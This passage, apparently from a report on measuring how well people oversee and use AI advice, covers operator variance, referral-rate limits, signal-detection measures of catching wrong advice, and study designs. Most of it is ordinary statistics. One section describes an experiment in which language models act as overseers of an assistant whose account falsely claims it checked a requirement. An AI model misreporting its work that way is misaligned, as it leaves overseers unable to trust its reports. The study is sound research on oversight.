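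V(operators) is the variance of the true gain across operators, V(cases) is its variance across cases, and V(rest) is the variance from everything else, including occasion noise. Suppose these are 36, 900 and 2,500 in squared percentage points, and five operators each judge the same 100 cases with and without the tool. The variance of the estimated gain is then 36/5 + 900/100 + 2,500/500 = 21.2, so the standard error is 4.6 points. If the tool appears to raise accuracy by 7 points, the conclusion depends on whether the analyst treats the operators, the cases or both as samples.

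| Treated as a sample | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and cases | 4.6 | −2.0 to 16.0 |
| Cases only | 3.7 | −0.3 to 14.3 |
| Operators only | 3.5 | 0.2 to 13.8 |
| Neither (500 separate readings) | 2.6 | 1.9 to 12.1 |

The last row makes the tool look clearly helpful because that analysis treats the 500 readings as independent, although they come from only five people and 100 cases. If only the cases are treated as a sample, the result applies only to these five operators, who may be unusually willing to use the tool, and if only the operators are, it applies only to these 100 cases, on which the tool may happen to do well. With so few operators, the correct interval is even wider than the one in the first row.

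Collecting more cases helps only up to a point. With five operators, the standard error falls to 2.9 points at 1,000 cases and can never fall below 2.7. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show the same limit with real data. Five radiologists read heart-vessel MRI scans of 114 patients, displayed in two ways. The average AUC was 0.941 for one display and 0.897 for the other, and the interval for the difference only just included zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, a new study would need 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

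Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for anyone who wants to generalise to other readers. With fewer, they suggest analysing the readers as fixed and saying so. They complain that published studies often don't state which population their conclusions cover.

*Docs are ROCs* (2020) criticises a method of averaging readers' performance that resamples only the cases, which leaves the differences between readers out of the standard errors. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (Huo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five doctors read 82 X-rays of children's hips, first without AI and four weeks later with it. The AUC of the three less experienced doctors rose by 0.083 on average, and each doctor's gain was statistically significant. But the test for each doctor treats only the X-rays as a sample, so it is evidence only about these three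 people. The 82 images also came from 70 children, and two views of the same hip aren't independent cases.

### HLH's referral rates

Most organisations have no test scores and have to compare operators on routine figures, such as how often each one refers a patient. HLH, the lung screening company, has published its figures for 136 radiologists in the 2025–26 financial year. The radiologists can refer a patient to a specialist meeting for a lung nodule or for an incidental finding, which is something else on the scan that may need treatment. NHS England sets fixed upper limits for both referral rates, and Babar and colleagues compared those limits with ones calculated from the radiologists' own figures.

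| | Lung nodules | Incidental findings |
|---|---|---|
| Average referral rate | 2.74% | 5.71% |
| Standard deviation | 0.85 points | 1.77 points |
| NHS England's limit | 7% | 8% |
| Radiologists above it | 0 | 10 |
| Average plus two standard deviations | 4.44% | 9.25% |
| Rounded limit used for flagging | 4.5% | 9% |
| Radiologists above it | 5 | 6 |

The fixed limit for nodules is five standard deviations above the average, so a radiologist could refer twice as many people as a typical colleague and still pass. Babar and colleagues suggest recalibrating this limit. For incidental findings, the fixed limit is the stricter one.

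They also calculated limits from the median, which a few radiologists with extreme values can't distort, and got 4.54% for nodules and 10.36% for incidental findings. They describe the two methods as agreeing closely, but the difference between 9.25% and 10.36% could determine whether managers contact several radiologists.

A statistical limit is based on the current group, so it can't show that the whole group has drifted. If every radiologist started referring twice as many people, the average and the standard deviation would both double, and the same five would stand out. Detecting the drift requires a limit set from outside the group or evidence about patient outcomes.

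Chance probably explains little of the spread over a full year. HLH reports more than 40,000 scans a month, so the radiologists might average about 3,000 a year each. At that volume, chance alone would give nodule referral rates a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with the 0.85 that HLH observed. The rest could come from differences in patients, in skill or in willingness to refer. For someone who reads only the minimum of 500 scans a year, chance alone would give about 0.7 points, so a single limit is more likely to flag people who read fewer scans by chance. Control limits that widen as the number of scans falls would be fairer.

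Quarterly figures are much noisier, which is why HLH uses a two-quarter rule for outliers. Babar and colleagues calculate that if a radiologist has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit by luck in one quarter, the chance of doing so twice in a row is 0.25%. But the 5% is assumed. A radiologist who reads the quarterly minimum of 125 scans and has a true incidental-finding rate of 5.71%, the average, will exceed 8% in about 10% of quarters. Her chance of doing so twice in a row is about 1%, four times their figure. The calculation also assumes that quarters are independent, but a radiologist whose sites have older or sicker patients will have them in both quarters.

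When HLH declares a radiologist an outlier, a specialist checks the last 25 cases the radiologist referred for the reason in question. If the specialist agrees with 80% of them, the uncertainty is about 18 percentage points either way. This is enough to find a radiologist whose referrals are mostly unjustified, but not to tell a good radiologist from an average one.

The paper also proposes lower limits of 1% for nodules and 2% for incidental findings, to identify radiologists who may be missing them. One radiologist fell below each limit. A low rate could also mean that a radiologist's patients were healthy, and Babar and colleagues say that the limits need checking against later cancers before anyone uses them to penalize radiologists.

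Radiologists with identical referral rates may still differ in skill, since two people can each refer 3% of patients and choose different ones. *The logic of medical reasoning* quotes a finding that differences in skill can explain 44% of the variation in pneumonia diagnoses. Asking radiologists to refer more or fewer patients would not change the part of the variation that comes from skill.

HLH also plotted the rolling-average referral rates of 144 radiologists, starting in their first month of screening. The rates vary widely at first and then converge on the pooled rate of 3.0%. Babar and colleagues attribute the early variation to low volumes, and chance alone would produce much of the pattern. If a radiologist's true rate is 3%, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points after 100 scans and 0.3 after 3,000, so equally good radiologists would also appear to converge as they read more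 scans. The plot therefore can't show whether HLH's feedback had any effect.

### When advice makes operators agree

HLH uses the average as a guide to what is right, which is reasonable when people make mistakes independently, because many of the mistakes then cancel out. But its radiologists all work with built-in nodule software, and the paper gives no unaided readings, so some of their agreement may come from the software.

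Studies find that AI advice makes people agree more. In Huo's study, agreement between the doctors rose from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.61. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports that agreement between pathologists also rose, and that junior readers gained most. When judging whether any cancer remained after drug treatment, pathologists working alone were wrong in 11.1% of readings. With AI advice, they corrected errors in 8.5% of readings but made new ones in 2.2%, which left 4.8% wrong. Nearly half of the remaining errors were therefore ones they had not made alone.

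Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) measured agreement and accuracy separately in *(De)Noise*. They asked 643 people to estimate the prices of the same 30 New York flats and then review their estimates. People who saw a computer model's price during the review changed 67% of their estimates, compared with 29% for those who didn't. With the model's advice, the average error fell by $104,863 and the average distance from the group's mean estimate fell by $122,188. The researchers note that people who follow the same advice trivially become more consistent. Accuracy also rose because the model was good, although its prices were off by an average of $143,200 in testing.

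Gains were smaller for participants who saw no suggested prices and instead compared pairs of flats that they had ranked differently from most people. Their errors fell by $33,132 and their distance from the group's mean by $26,486. The software that chose the pairs had learned only from other people's comparisons, so an organisation could use this method without reference answers, but it would also pass on any mistake that most people share.

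The danger arises when a second person is supposed to catch the first one's errors. Suppose each operator working alone gets 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, their errors are independent, and the tool gets 90 right. The table compares operators working alone with operators who accept all of the tool's advice and, more realistically, with operators who each accept its wrong advice 70% of the time and err on 3% of the cases it gets right.

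| Per 100 cases | Unaided | Accept everything | Accept 70% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per operator | 15 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Cases on which two operators agree | 74.5 | 100 | 90.6 |
| Cases on which both are wrong | 2.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Cases on which most of five operators are wrong | 2.7 | 10 | 8.4 |

With the tool, every operator makes fewer errors and agreement rises, but two operators are wrong on the same case at least twice as often as before. Without the tool, each operator made 15 errors, and colleagues could have caught most of them because their own errors were mostly on other cases. With the tool, the operators' errors fall on the same ten cases, and a second reader who sees the same advice is less likely to notice them.

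Whether this happens in practice depends on how scattered people's errors were without AI support. If the unaided operators' errors all fell on 30 hard cases, each with a 50% chance of error, two operators would both be wrong on 7.5 cases on average. The operators who accept 70% of the wrong advice would then do better even as a pair. To find out, an organisation can have operators work through the shared case set with and without AI support, and count the cases on which two operators are both wrong.

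A noise audit alone can't detect an error that all operators share. With errors measured in hundreds of pounds, the three claims adjusters had a mean squared error of 100, of which 64 was noise. If the insurer's software overestimated every repair by £1,200 and all three adjusters entered its figure, noise would fall to zero but the mean squared error would rise to 144.

HLH's comparison with the average has the same weakness. Suppose the nodule software often missed one type of nodule and the radiologists came to rely on the software. All their referral rates would fall, and so would the average, so nobody would be an outlier.

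## Telling right advice from wrong advice

Comparing operators with one another can't expose an error that the tool leads all of them to make. To find such errors, an organisation has to look at what each operator does when the advice is wrong. It can do this by giving all operators the same cases and checking their decisions against reference answers.

An operator can accept right advice, reject right advice (underreliance), accept wrong advice (overreliance) or reject wrong advice. Two conditional rates summarise these results. The success rate on right advice is the share of right-advice cases that the operator decides correctly, and the success rate on wrong advice is the same share among wrong-advice cases. If a question has more than two possible answers, a doctor may reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one, so scorers should mark the final answer, not whether the doctor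 rejected the advice.

### Three operators and 200 cases

Suppose three operators judge the same 200 yes-or-no cases, and the tool's advice is wrong on 40 of them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (of 40) | 28 | 36 | 12 |
| Right advice rejected (of 160) | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Success rate on wrong advice | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| Success rate on right advice | 90% | 70% | 80% |
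| Override rate | 22% | 42% | 22% |
| Accuracy on the set | 86% | 74% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 5% of advice is wrong | 89% | 71% | 77.5% |

The last two rows come from one formula:

assisted accuracy = tool's accuracy × success rate on right advice + tool's error rate × success rate on wrong advice

On the set, the tool is right 80% of the time, so A's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.86. If the tool is right 95% of the time in routine work, A's accuracy there is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.89. The change also reverses the order of B and C, because B catches most errors, and that matters much less when 5% of the advice is wrong than when 20% is.

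All three would do worse in routine work than someone who accepted all of the tool's advice and scored 95%. In 1,000 routine cases, A would correct 35 of the tool's 50 errors but reject its advice in 95 cases where it was right. Her rejections raise accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than one case in eight.

That comparison weights all errors equally. If the cases are an AI agent's proposals and wrong advice means a harmful proposal, B would stop 45 of the 50 harmful proposals and A would stop 35. B would also refuse 285 harmless proposals, compared with A's 95. B is the better approver if letting one harmful proposal through is worse than refusing 19 harmless ones.

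The formula assumes that operators behave in routine work as they did on the set. This is doubtful because people tend to check less when errors are rare. The formula also assumes that the wrong-advice cases resemble the tool's routine errors, so missed cancers and false alarms need separate success rates, each weighted by how often that error occurs in routine work.

### Discrimination and criterion

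A and B have very different accuracy, but they are equally good at telling wrong advice from right. Signal detection theory, a model of how people pick out a signal (here, wrong advice) from noise, separates this ability from how readily they object.

In the model, each piece of advice causes the operator some doubt. The amount of doubt follows one bell curve for right advice and another, centred on stronger doubt, for wrong advice. The operator objects whenever the doubt exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those centres. An operator with a positive c objects only when the doubt is strong, and one with a negative c objects readily.

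d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects, and F is the share of right advice that the operator rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.282 and z(0.1) is −1.282.

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.524 | −1.282 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| B | 1.282 | −0.524 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
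| C | −0.524 | −0.842 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

B could match A's results by demanding stronger evidence before objecting, without learning anything new about the cases. C has to get better at recognising errors, which moving the threshold would not achieve. With 40 wrong-advice cases, each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.25, so C's true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. That range includes 0, so C may be objecting at random.

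*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the basic version of the model assumes both curves have the same spread. If doubt about wrong advice varies more from case to case than doubt about right advice, two operators with the same d′ may not be equally good at telling right advice from wrong. Organisers can't test the assumption with a single pair of rates. They would need operators to rate their confidence in each piece of advice, which gives several thresholds per person.

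The formula also fails at the extremes, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each number of cases, so someone who rejects all 40 pieces of wrong advice gets a rate of 40.5/41. This correction can give a misleading d′ when the numbers of right and wrong pieces of advice differ. An operator who accepted all 200 pieces of advice would get a corrected d′ of 0.49, higher than C's. It is better to report that such a person showed no discrimination.

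Separating d′ from c also helps to judge attempts to make operators more careful. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, warns that measures against automation bias could lead overseers to discount the system's output too much, and that the law may give providers a reason to encourage this. In the model, a general warning to operators about automation bias changes c. It makes an operator like A behave like B, who catches more errors but also rejects more good advice.

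### What an override rate cannot show

A and C each overrode 22% of the advice, but 28 of A's 44 overrides were right, compared with only 12 of C's. A manager who looked only at the override rates would see no difference between them.

The override rate also depends on how often the tool is wrong. With the same habits, A would override 22% of the advice on the set and 13% in routine work. If a software update halved the tool's errors, she would override less often and might seem to have become complacent.

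If the tool's error rate is known, subtracting the override rate gives the minimum share of decisions that followed wrong advice. If the tool is wrong on 5% of cases and an office overrides 2%, at least 3% of the office's decisions followed wrong advice. Spanish police officers followed the VioGén risk assessment in 95% of cases, so if the system was wrong in 12%, they accepted wrong advice in at least 7%. When the error rate and the override rate are equal, the minimum is zero.

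### Comparing a first answer with a final one

A's d′ doesn't show whether she used the tool at all, because someone who never looked at the advice could produce exactly the same results as someone who weighed it. An organisation can tell the two apart by recording each operator's answer before and after she sees the advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built their measures on this sequence. They leave out the cases on which the first answer and the advice agree, because an unchanged answer there could reflect either the tool's influence or the person's own judgment. On the rest, they calculate two rates:

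- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the operator switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the operator kept her answer.

The table shows two operators whose final answers match A's.

| | Weighs the advice | Ignores the advice |
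|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 81% | 86% |
| First answer wrong, advice right | 30 cases, switched on 14 | 16 cases, switched on 0 |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 32 cases, kept her answer on 28 | 28 cases, kept her answer on 28 |
| Relative AI reliance | 47% | 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 88% | 100% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 86% | 86% |

The method assumes that asking operators for a first answer doesn't change what they do next. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) question this in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, because people may stick to their first answer. They also point out that in many workplaces nobody decides before seeing the advice, and someone approving an AI agent's actions never can. Each rate is also based on few cases, between 16 and 32 in this example, although the set has 200.

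Researchers don't agree on the labels. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three ways of classifying the same results. When someone's first answer is wrong and they switch to right advice, this is called "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. A report should therefore give the counts as well as the labels.

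*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence in this form. It reanalyses ten datasets in which 1,229 people judged skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, news headlines and other material. The tools were right 77% of the time. When advice contradicted their own judgment, people adopted it only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a strong readiness to object. (Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as the hit, so their c has the opposite sign.) For four datasets, they had to infer the acceptance rates by comparing separate groups, because nobody had recorded people's first answers.

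People in these studies rejected too much good advice and were poor at spotting bad advice. The researchers found no systematic difference in d′ or c between strong and weak performers, and the tool's explanations did not consistently help.

They also calculated what would happen if a second person, working without advice, settled each disagreement between the first person and the tool. These tiebreakers sided with the tool 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher than with ordinary advice, because the tools were right far more often than wrong. In this arrangement nobody has to judge advice, but about a fifth to a half of cases need a second person.

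### Poor reliance or failure to tell cases apart

The usual definition counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even if no sensible person could have known the advice was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the operator with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows the probabilities. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the operator goes with the tool.

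Suppose a radiologist's own answer differs from the tool's on 100 yes-or-no cases. The image is blurred in 50 cases, where the tool is right 80% of the time, and clear in the other 50, where it is right 40% of the time. She follows the tool on 45 blurred and 15 clear cases, chosen at random within each group.

1. Always following the tool would give 40 + 20 = 60 right answers, and always following her own judgment would give 40. The better of the two, 60, is the baseline.
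2. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool on blurred images and herself on clear ones, which gives 40 + 30 = 70. The most anyone can gain over the baseline is therefore 10.
3. The radiologist can expect 64 right answers.
4. She followed the tool 60 times, and the ideal decision-maker would do so 50 times. If she had to follow it 60 times but chose the best cases, she would get 68.

The reliance loss is (70 − 68) / 10, or 20% of the possible gain, and comes from following the tool too often. The discrimination loss is (68 − 64) / 10, or 40%, and comes from following it on the wrong cases. Advising her to trust the tool less would recover at most the reliance loss, while showing her that the tool is weak on clear images could recover both.

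This method assumes that the operator makes her own prediction for each case, looks at the advice before deciding, and settles on either her prediction or the AI's. It also needs an estimate of what the ideal decision-maker could achieve, which is hard when every case is unique. Treating the recorded outcomes as the true odds overstates what the ideal decision-maker could achieve and tends to inflate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that an estimate based on groups of similar cases supported their conclusions.

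Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered logic questions from a law school entrance test with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the advice more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced performance very little. Nearly all of the performance loss came from following the advice on the wrong questions.

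### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how radiologists respond to false alarms from an AI program that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. Nine readers, three at each of three levels of experience, examined 20 brain scans twice, once with the program's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose ten of the scans because the program had marked at least one harmless structure on each as an aneurysm during routine practice. Before the test, they showed the readers five examples in which the program was right, to build their trust.

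| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless structures rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same, with the false alarm | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Follow-up MRI scans recommended, without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| The same, with the false alarm | 21 | 9 | 6 |

Only the change among inexperienced readers was statistically significant. Some of the 12 changed ratings may have moved only from "certainly" to "likely" no aneurysm, which Kim and colleagues still count as a correct negative. Even so, those patients would have had more scans. The program also helped the inexperienced readers, who found every aneurysm with it and 69% without it.

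With three people in each group, the study is too small to show how much experience protects readers in general. In the 2023 mammography experiment that EDPS cites, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of experience. Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms. The program didn't overlook an aneurysm on any scan in the set, and many readers said they trusted it not to. All three groups might have done worse on a test that included misses.

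The readers' comments show that c depends on more than confidence in the tool. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding the program marked, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. More practice at telling aneurysms from harmless structures would not change this concern.

The trial with 44 AI-trained physicians tested advice in words and found that deliberate errors in a language model's recommendations lowered diagnostic scores by 11.6 points. A total score can't separate d′ from c. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports separate rates. Its participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases when the advice came alone and in 37.7% when it came with a written explanation, a difference well within chance. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 points, but the paper warns against concluding that they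 helped people tell right advice from wrong advice.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals for both effects were wide and only just excluded zero. People seem to have deferred more to the tool, whether or not it was right.

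*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used five language models, rather than people, as overseers in a task much like approving an AI agent's proposals. Each model judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. When a recommendation broke a requirement, the reviews shown beside it always included the one that exposed the error. The researchers varied the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation, from no account to a step-by-step description with the false claim that the assistant had checked the broken requirement.

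The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the account said. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The share barely changed for Anthropic's two models. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced false rejections but did not eliminate them.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as a change in criterion. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the errors were so easy to catch. If the most affected model caught 99% of errors throughout, its calculated d′ would fall from about 2.1 to 0.6, and c would change too. Testing the interpretation requires errors hard enough that operators miss some. The result also may not carry over to people, who might skim a long account instead of finding more in it to doubt. Repeating the experiment with human approvers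 would show which they do.

### The operator who redoes every case

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee a language model that had marked student tests. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the model's. Afterwards they said the goal was unachievable and the method inefficient. The workshops collected opinions and interface designs, so they don't show how many errors the participants caught.

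An operator who ignores the advice can have an excellent d′. The one in the earlier table has the same d′ as A, 1.81, and all of it comes from her own knowledge of the cases. This is good oversight if she is more accurate than the tool or if the organisation wants an independent second opinion. But she gains nothing from the tool where it is better than she is, and she saves no time. Her relative AI reliance of 0% indicates the first problem, but detecting the second requires a record of her working time.

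Recording a first answer also makes every operator judge every case twice. Kim's readers looked at the program's marks before the scan and finished in 136 seconds on average, compared with 179 without AI. Requiring them to read the scan first would have tested a way of working they don't use when the software is there to save time.

Faas's participants suggested checking only some tests, such as those with full marks or zero, or those where the model's marks would fail the student. Suppose an operator inspects 60 of the 200 cases at random, judges them perfectly and accepts the rest. On average, she would reject 12 of the 40 pieces of wrong advice and no right advice. Her accuracy on the set is 86%, the same as A's, and in routine work it would be 96.5%, higher than A's and higher than if she accepted everything. With the usual correction, her d′ is 2.2, although she lets 28 errors through.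 d′ is calculated as if she weighed every case, so it is misleading for someone who doesn't look at most of them. Organisers should record which cases each operator opened and report d′ only for those, alongside the share opened.

### The operator who is right to defer

In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the tool was right 87% of the time. Someone who accepted all of its advice would be right 87% of the time, but she would be wrong whenever the tool was. Under the case-by-case definition, each of those errors is overreliance, but rejecting advice on a hunch would have made her less accurate.

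Schemmer and colleagues accept this conclusion for errors with no recognisable pattern. If nobody can detect the tool's errors, people should always follow it when it is better on average than they are and never when it is worse. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes separate terms for the two standards. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether each piece of accepted advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance by whether following the advice was a sensible policy. The hotel-review operator fails the first standard and passes the second. Guo's measure also shows no poor reliance on her part, but it is otherwise uninformative here, because even an ideal decision-maker could barely improve on the tool and the measure expresses losses as fractions of that tiny gain.

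Accepting all of a tool's advice can be close to the best policy even for someone who recognises many of its errors. Operator A has a d′ of 1.81. If the tool is wrong on 5% of cases and all errors are equally serious, she does best by objecting to less than 2% of the advice, which catches about a quarter of the errors. Her accuracy would then be 95.6%, compared with 95% if she accepted everything. She should object more often only if accepting wrong advice is much more harmful than rejecting right advice, as it usually is in cancer screening or when an agent asks to delete data.

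An organisation can help its operators detect wrong advice by giving them a way to check it. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the person check the answer, as a path drawn through a maze does. In all five studies they list with explanations of this kind, people using the tool did better than either people or the tool alone. Fok and Weld chose the studies to support a theory, so this consistent result is weaker evidence than it appears, but the idea is easy to apply. An agent that asks to delete a folder could show the backup log and a list of the programs that still use the folder. Until operators have something like that to check, accepting everything may be sensible, but their approval is not an independent safeguard.

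## Separating the person's skill from the tool's skill

Operator A has a tool that is right on 90% of cases. She succeeds on 95% of the cases where its advice is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. Operator B, at another office, has a tool that is right on 75% of cases. He succeeds on 94% of the cases where its advice is right and 72% of those where it is wrong. Both succeed on 88.5% of their cases overall.

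Because the tools differ so much, a manager might want to know how A and B would compare if they used the same one. By the accuracy formula, with a tool that is right 80% of the time, A would score 82.0% and B 89.6%. B now looks much better because he catches most of his tool's errors, while A catches few of hers.

But the calculation assumes that each person's success rates would carry over to the new tool. Suppose both offices handle the same 100 cases, which fall into three groups.

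| | Cases | Correct decisions by A | Correct decisions by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools right | 75 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Only A's tool right | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Both tools wrong | 10 | 3 | 3 |

A's tool gives correct advice on 90 cases, and she gets 85.5 of them right, or 95%. On the other 10 she gets 3 right, or 30%. B's tool gives correct advice on 75 cases, and he gets 70.5 of them right, or 94%. On the other 25 he gets 18 right, or 72%. These are the figures from the puzzle, yet A and B decide every case the same way. If both ignore the tool, both will also score 88.5% with the 80% tool, and B's 7.6-point lead will disappear.

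Operator B looked better at catching errors only because his weaker tool fails on 15 easy cases that either operator would get right. An operator's success rate with one tool carries over to another if the two tools' errors are about equally hard to spot and the operator checks as carefully when errors are rare as when they are common. Routine records can't show whether either condition holds. To find out who is better, the offices would have to give both operators the same cases with the same saved advice.

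### Gain over the person and synergy

Suppose a radiologist gets 78% of a set of cases right without software. The software alone gets 85% right, and the radiologist with the software gets 88%.

- Her unaided skill is what she can do without the tool, measured here by the 78%.
- Tool-alone performance is the 85%.
- Her skill with the tool is how well she decides when she has its advice. The 88% measures it only in comparison with colleagues who had the same cases and advice, because part of the 88% belongs to the software.
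- The gain over the person is 88 − 78 = 10 points.
- Synergy is assisted performance minus the better of the other two scores, so 88 − 85 = 3 points.

If she had scored 82% with the software, the gain would still be 4 points but synergy would be −3. The hospital would be right to give her the software, but letting the software decide alone would be more accurate. The hospital may have other reasons to keep her, such as legal requirements. Many authors use "synergy" for the gain over the person, so it helps to check which score they subtracted.

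The stricter measure is also biased, because the better of two noisy scores is usually too high. If the person and the tool are both truly right 80% of the time, and each judges a separate random sample of 100 cases, the higher score will average about 82.3%. A team that is also truly right 80% of the time would then seem to lose 2.3 points by working together.

A tool's performance on its own also depends on who runs it. A program that marks X-rays gives one answer per image, but a language model's answer depends on the prompt. In Goh's trial, the researchers had refined the prompt themselves, so GPT-4's 92% measures how well the model did with their prompting.

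### Designs that separate the scores

In a three-arm study, such as Goh's trial, researchers randomly assign operators to work with or without the tool and run the tool alone on the same cases. This gives the average gain and the average synergy, but researchers can't tell which operators gained because nobody works both ways. They also need many operators, about 40 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain if scores have a standard deviation of 8 points.

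In a crossover, every operator works both with and without the tool, and half of them start with it. If each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.7, about a dozen operators are enough to detect the same gain. Operators may remember cases, so researchers leave a washout period between the two rounds, usually several weeks. Huo's study of hip X-rays had such a gap, but all the doctors read without AI first, so anything they learned from the first reading is counted as a benefit of the AI.

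A washout period lets operators forget specific cases, but they keep any lasting skill they learned from the tool. Suppose operators score 80% without the tool and 86% with it, and using it raises their later unaided score by 2 points. Those who start with the tool score 86% and then 82%, a difference of 4 points. Those who start without it score 80% and then 86%, a difference of 6. The average difference is 5 points, which understates the tool's 6-point effect. Comparing only the first rounds gives the correct 6 points, but loses the crossover's advantage of needing fewer operators.

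Neither design separates a person's general skill with tools from her fit with a particular tool. Separating them requires a crossed design, in which several operators each use several tools. The table gives the share of correct decisions in an invented example.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Tool 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator P | 79 | 77 | 84 | 80 |
| Operator Q | 77 | 84 | 91 | 84 |
| Operator R | 84 | 91 | 89 | 88 |
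| Average | 80 | 84 | 88 | 84 |

Q is 4 points better than P on average, but an organisation that owned only Tool 1 would see P ahead by 2 and might promote the wrong person. P and Tool 1 each average 4 points below the overall average, so the expected score for that pair is 76. The pair scored 3 points higher because of the pairing or luck. With 100 cases in each cell, chance gives each score a standard error of about 3.7 points, so an organisation needs more cases or repeated rounds to distinguish a pairing effect from luck. Earlier versions of the same tool can serve as the extra tools if somebody has kept their output.

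Sequential reading, in which operators answer before and after they see the advice, takes the least operator time because one sitting gives scores with and without advice. People may stick to their first answer, but a second look at the case could also improve their answers without any advice. To measure the effect of the second look, the organisers can ask for a second answer on a random share of cases without showing advice, then subtract the improvement on those cases from the improvement on the others.

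### What the experiments found

The best-known summary of such experiments is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

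The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved chatbots. According to a 2025 reanalysis, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, participants typically took part in a single session. The average therefore describes people new to a tool, and may underestimate how well operators perform after using one for years.

In a second study from 2024, Feiyang Yu and colleagues tested 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray reading tasks to see who gains from AI help. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI helped someone, and radiologists with weak unaided scores did not consistently gain more. Wrong AI predictions made performance worse.

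Many people expect weaker operators to gain most from AI support, and an analysis will nearly always show this if it uses the same unaided cases to rank operators and to calculate their gains. Suppose everyone's true accuracy is 80% unaided and 85% assisted. An operator who scores 74% unaided through bad luck will seem to gain 11 points, and one who scores 86% through good luck will seem to lose one. To avoid this, an analyst can rank operators on half of the unaided cases and use the other half as the baseline for their gains.

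*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested programmers on tasks made from 45 templates, each of which obscures an ordinary programming problem with vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code. The benchmark includes a template only if a standard AI agent solved at most 5% of the tasks made from it and every other leading model solved at most 10%. The participants were 45 computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Different people attempted each problem in the two conditions, so nobody could reuse a remembered solution.

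| Tasks passed | Alone | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Medium | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Hard | 2 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| All | 17 of 90 (18.9%) | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
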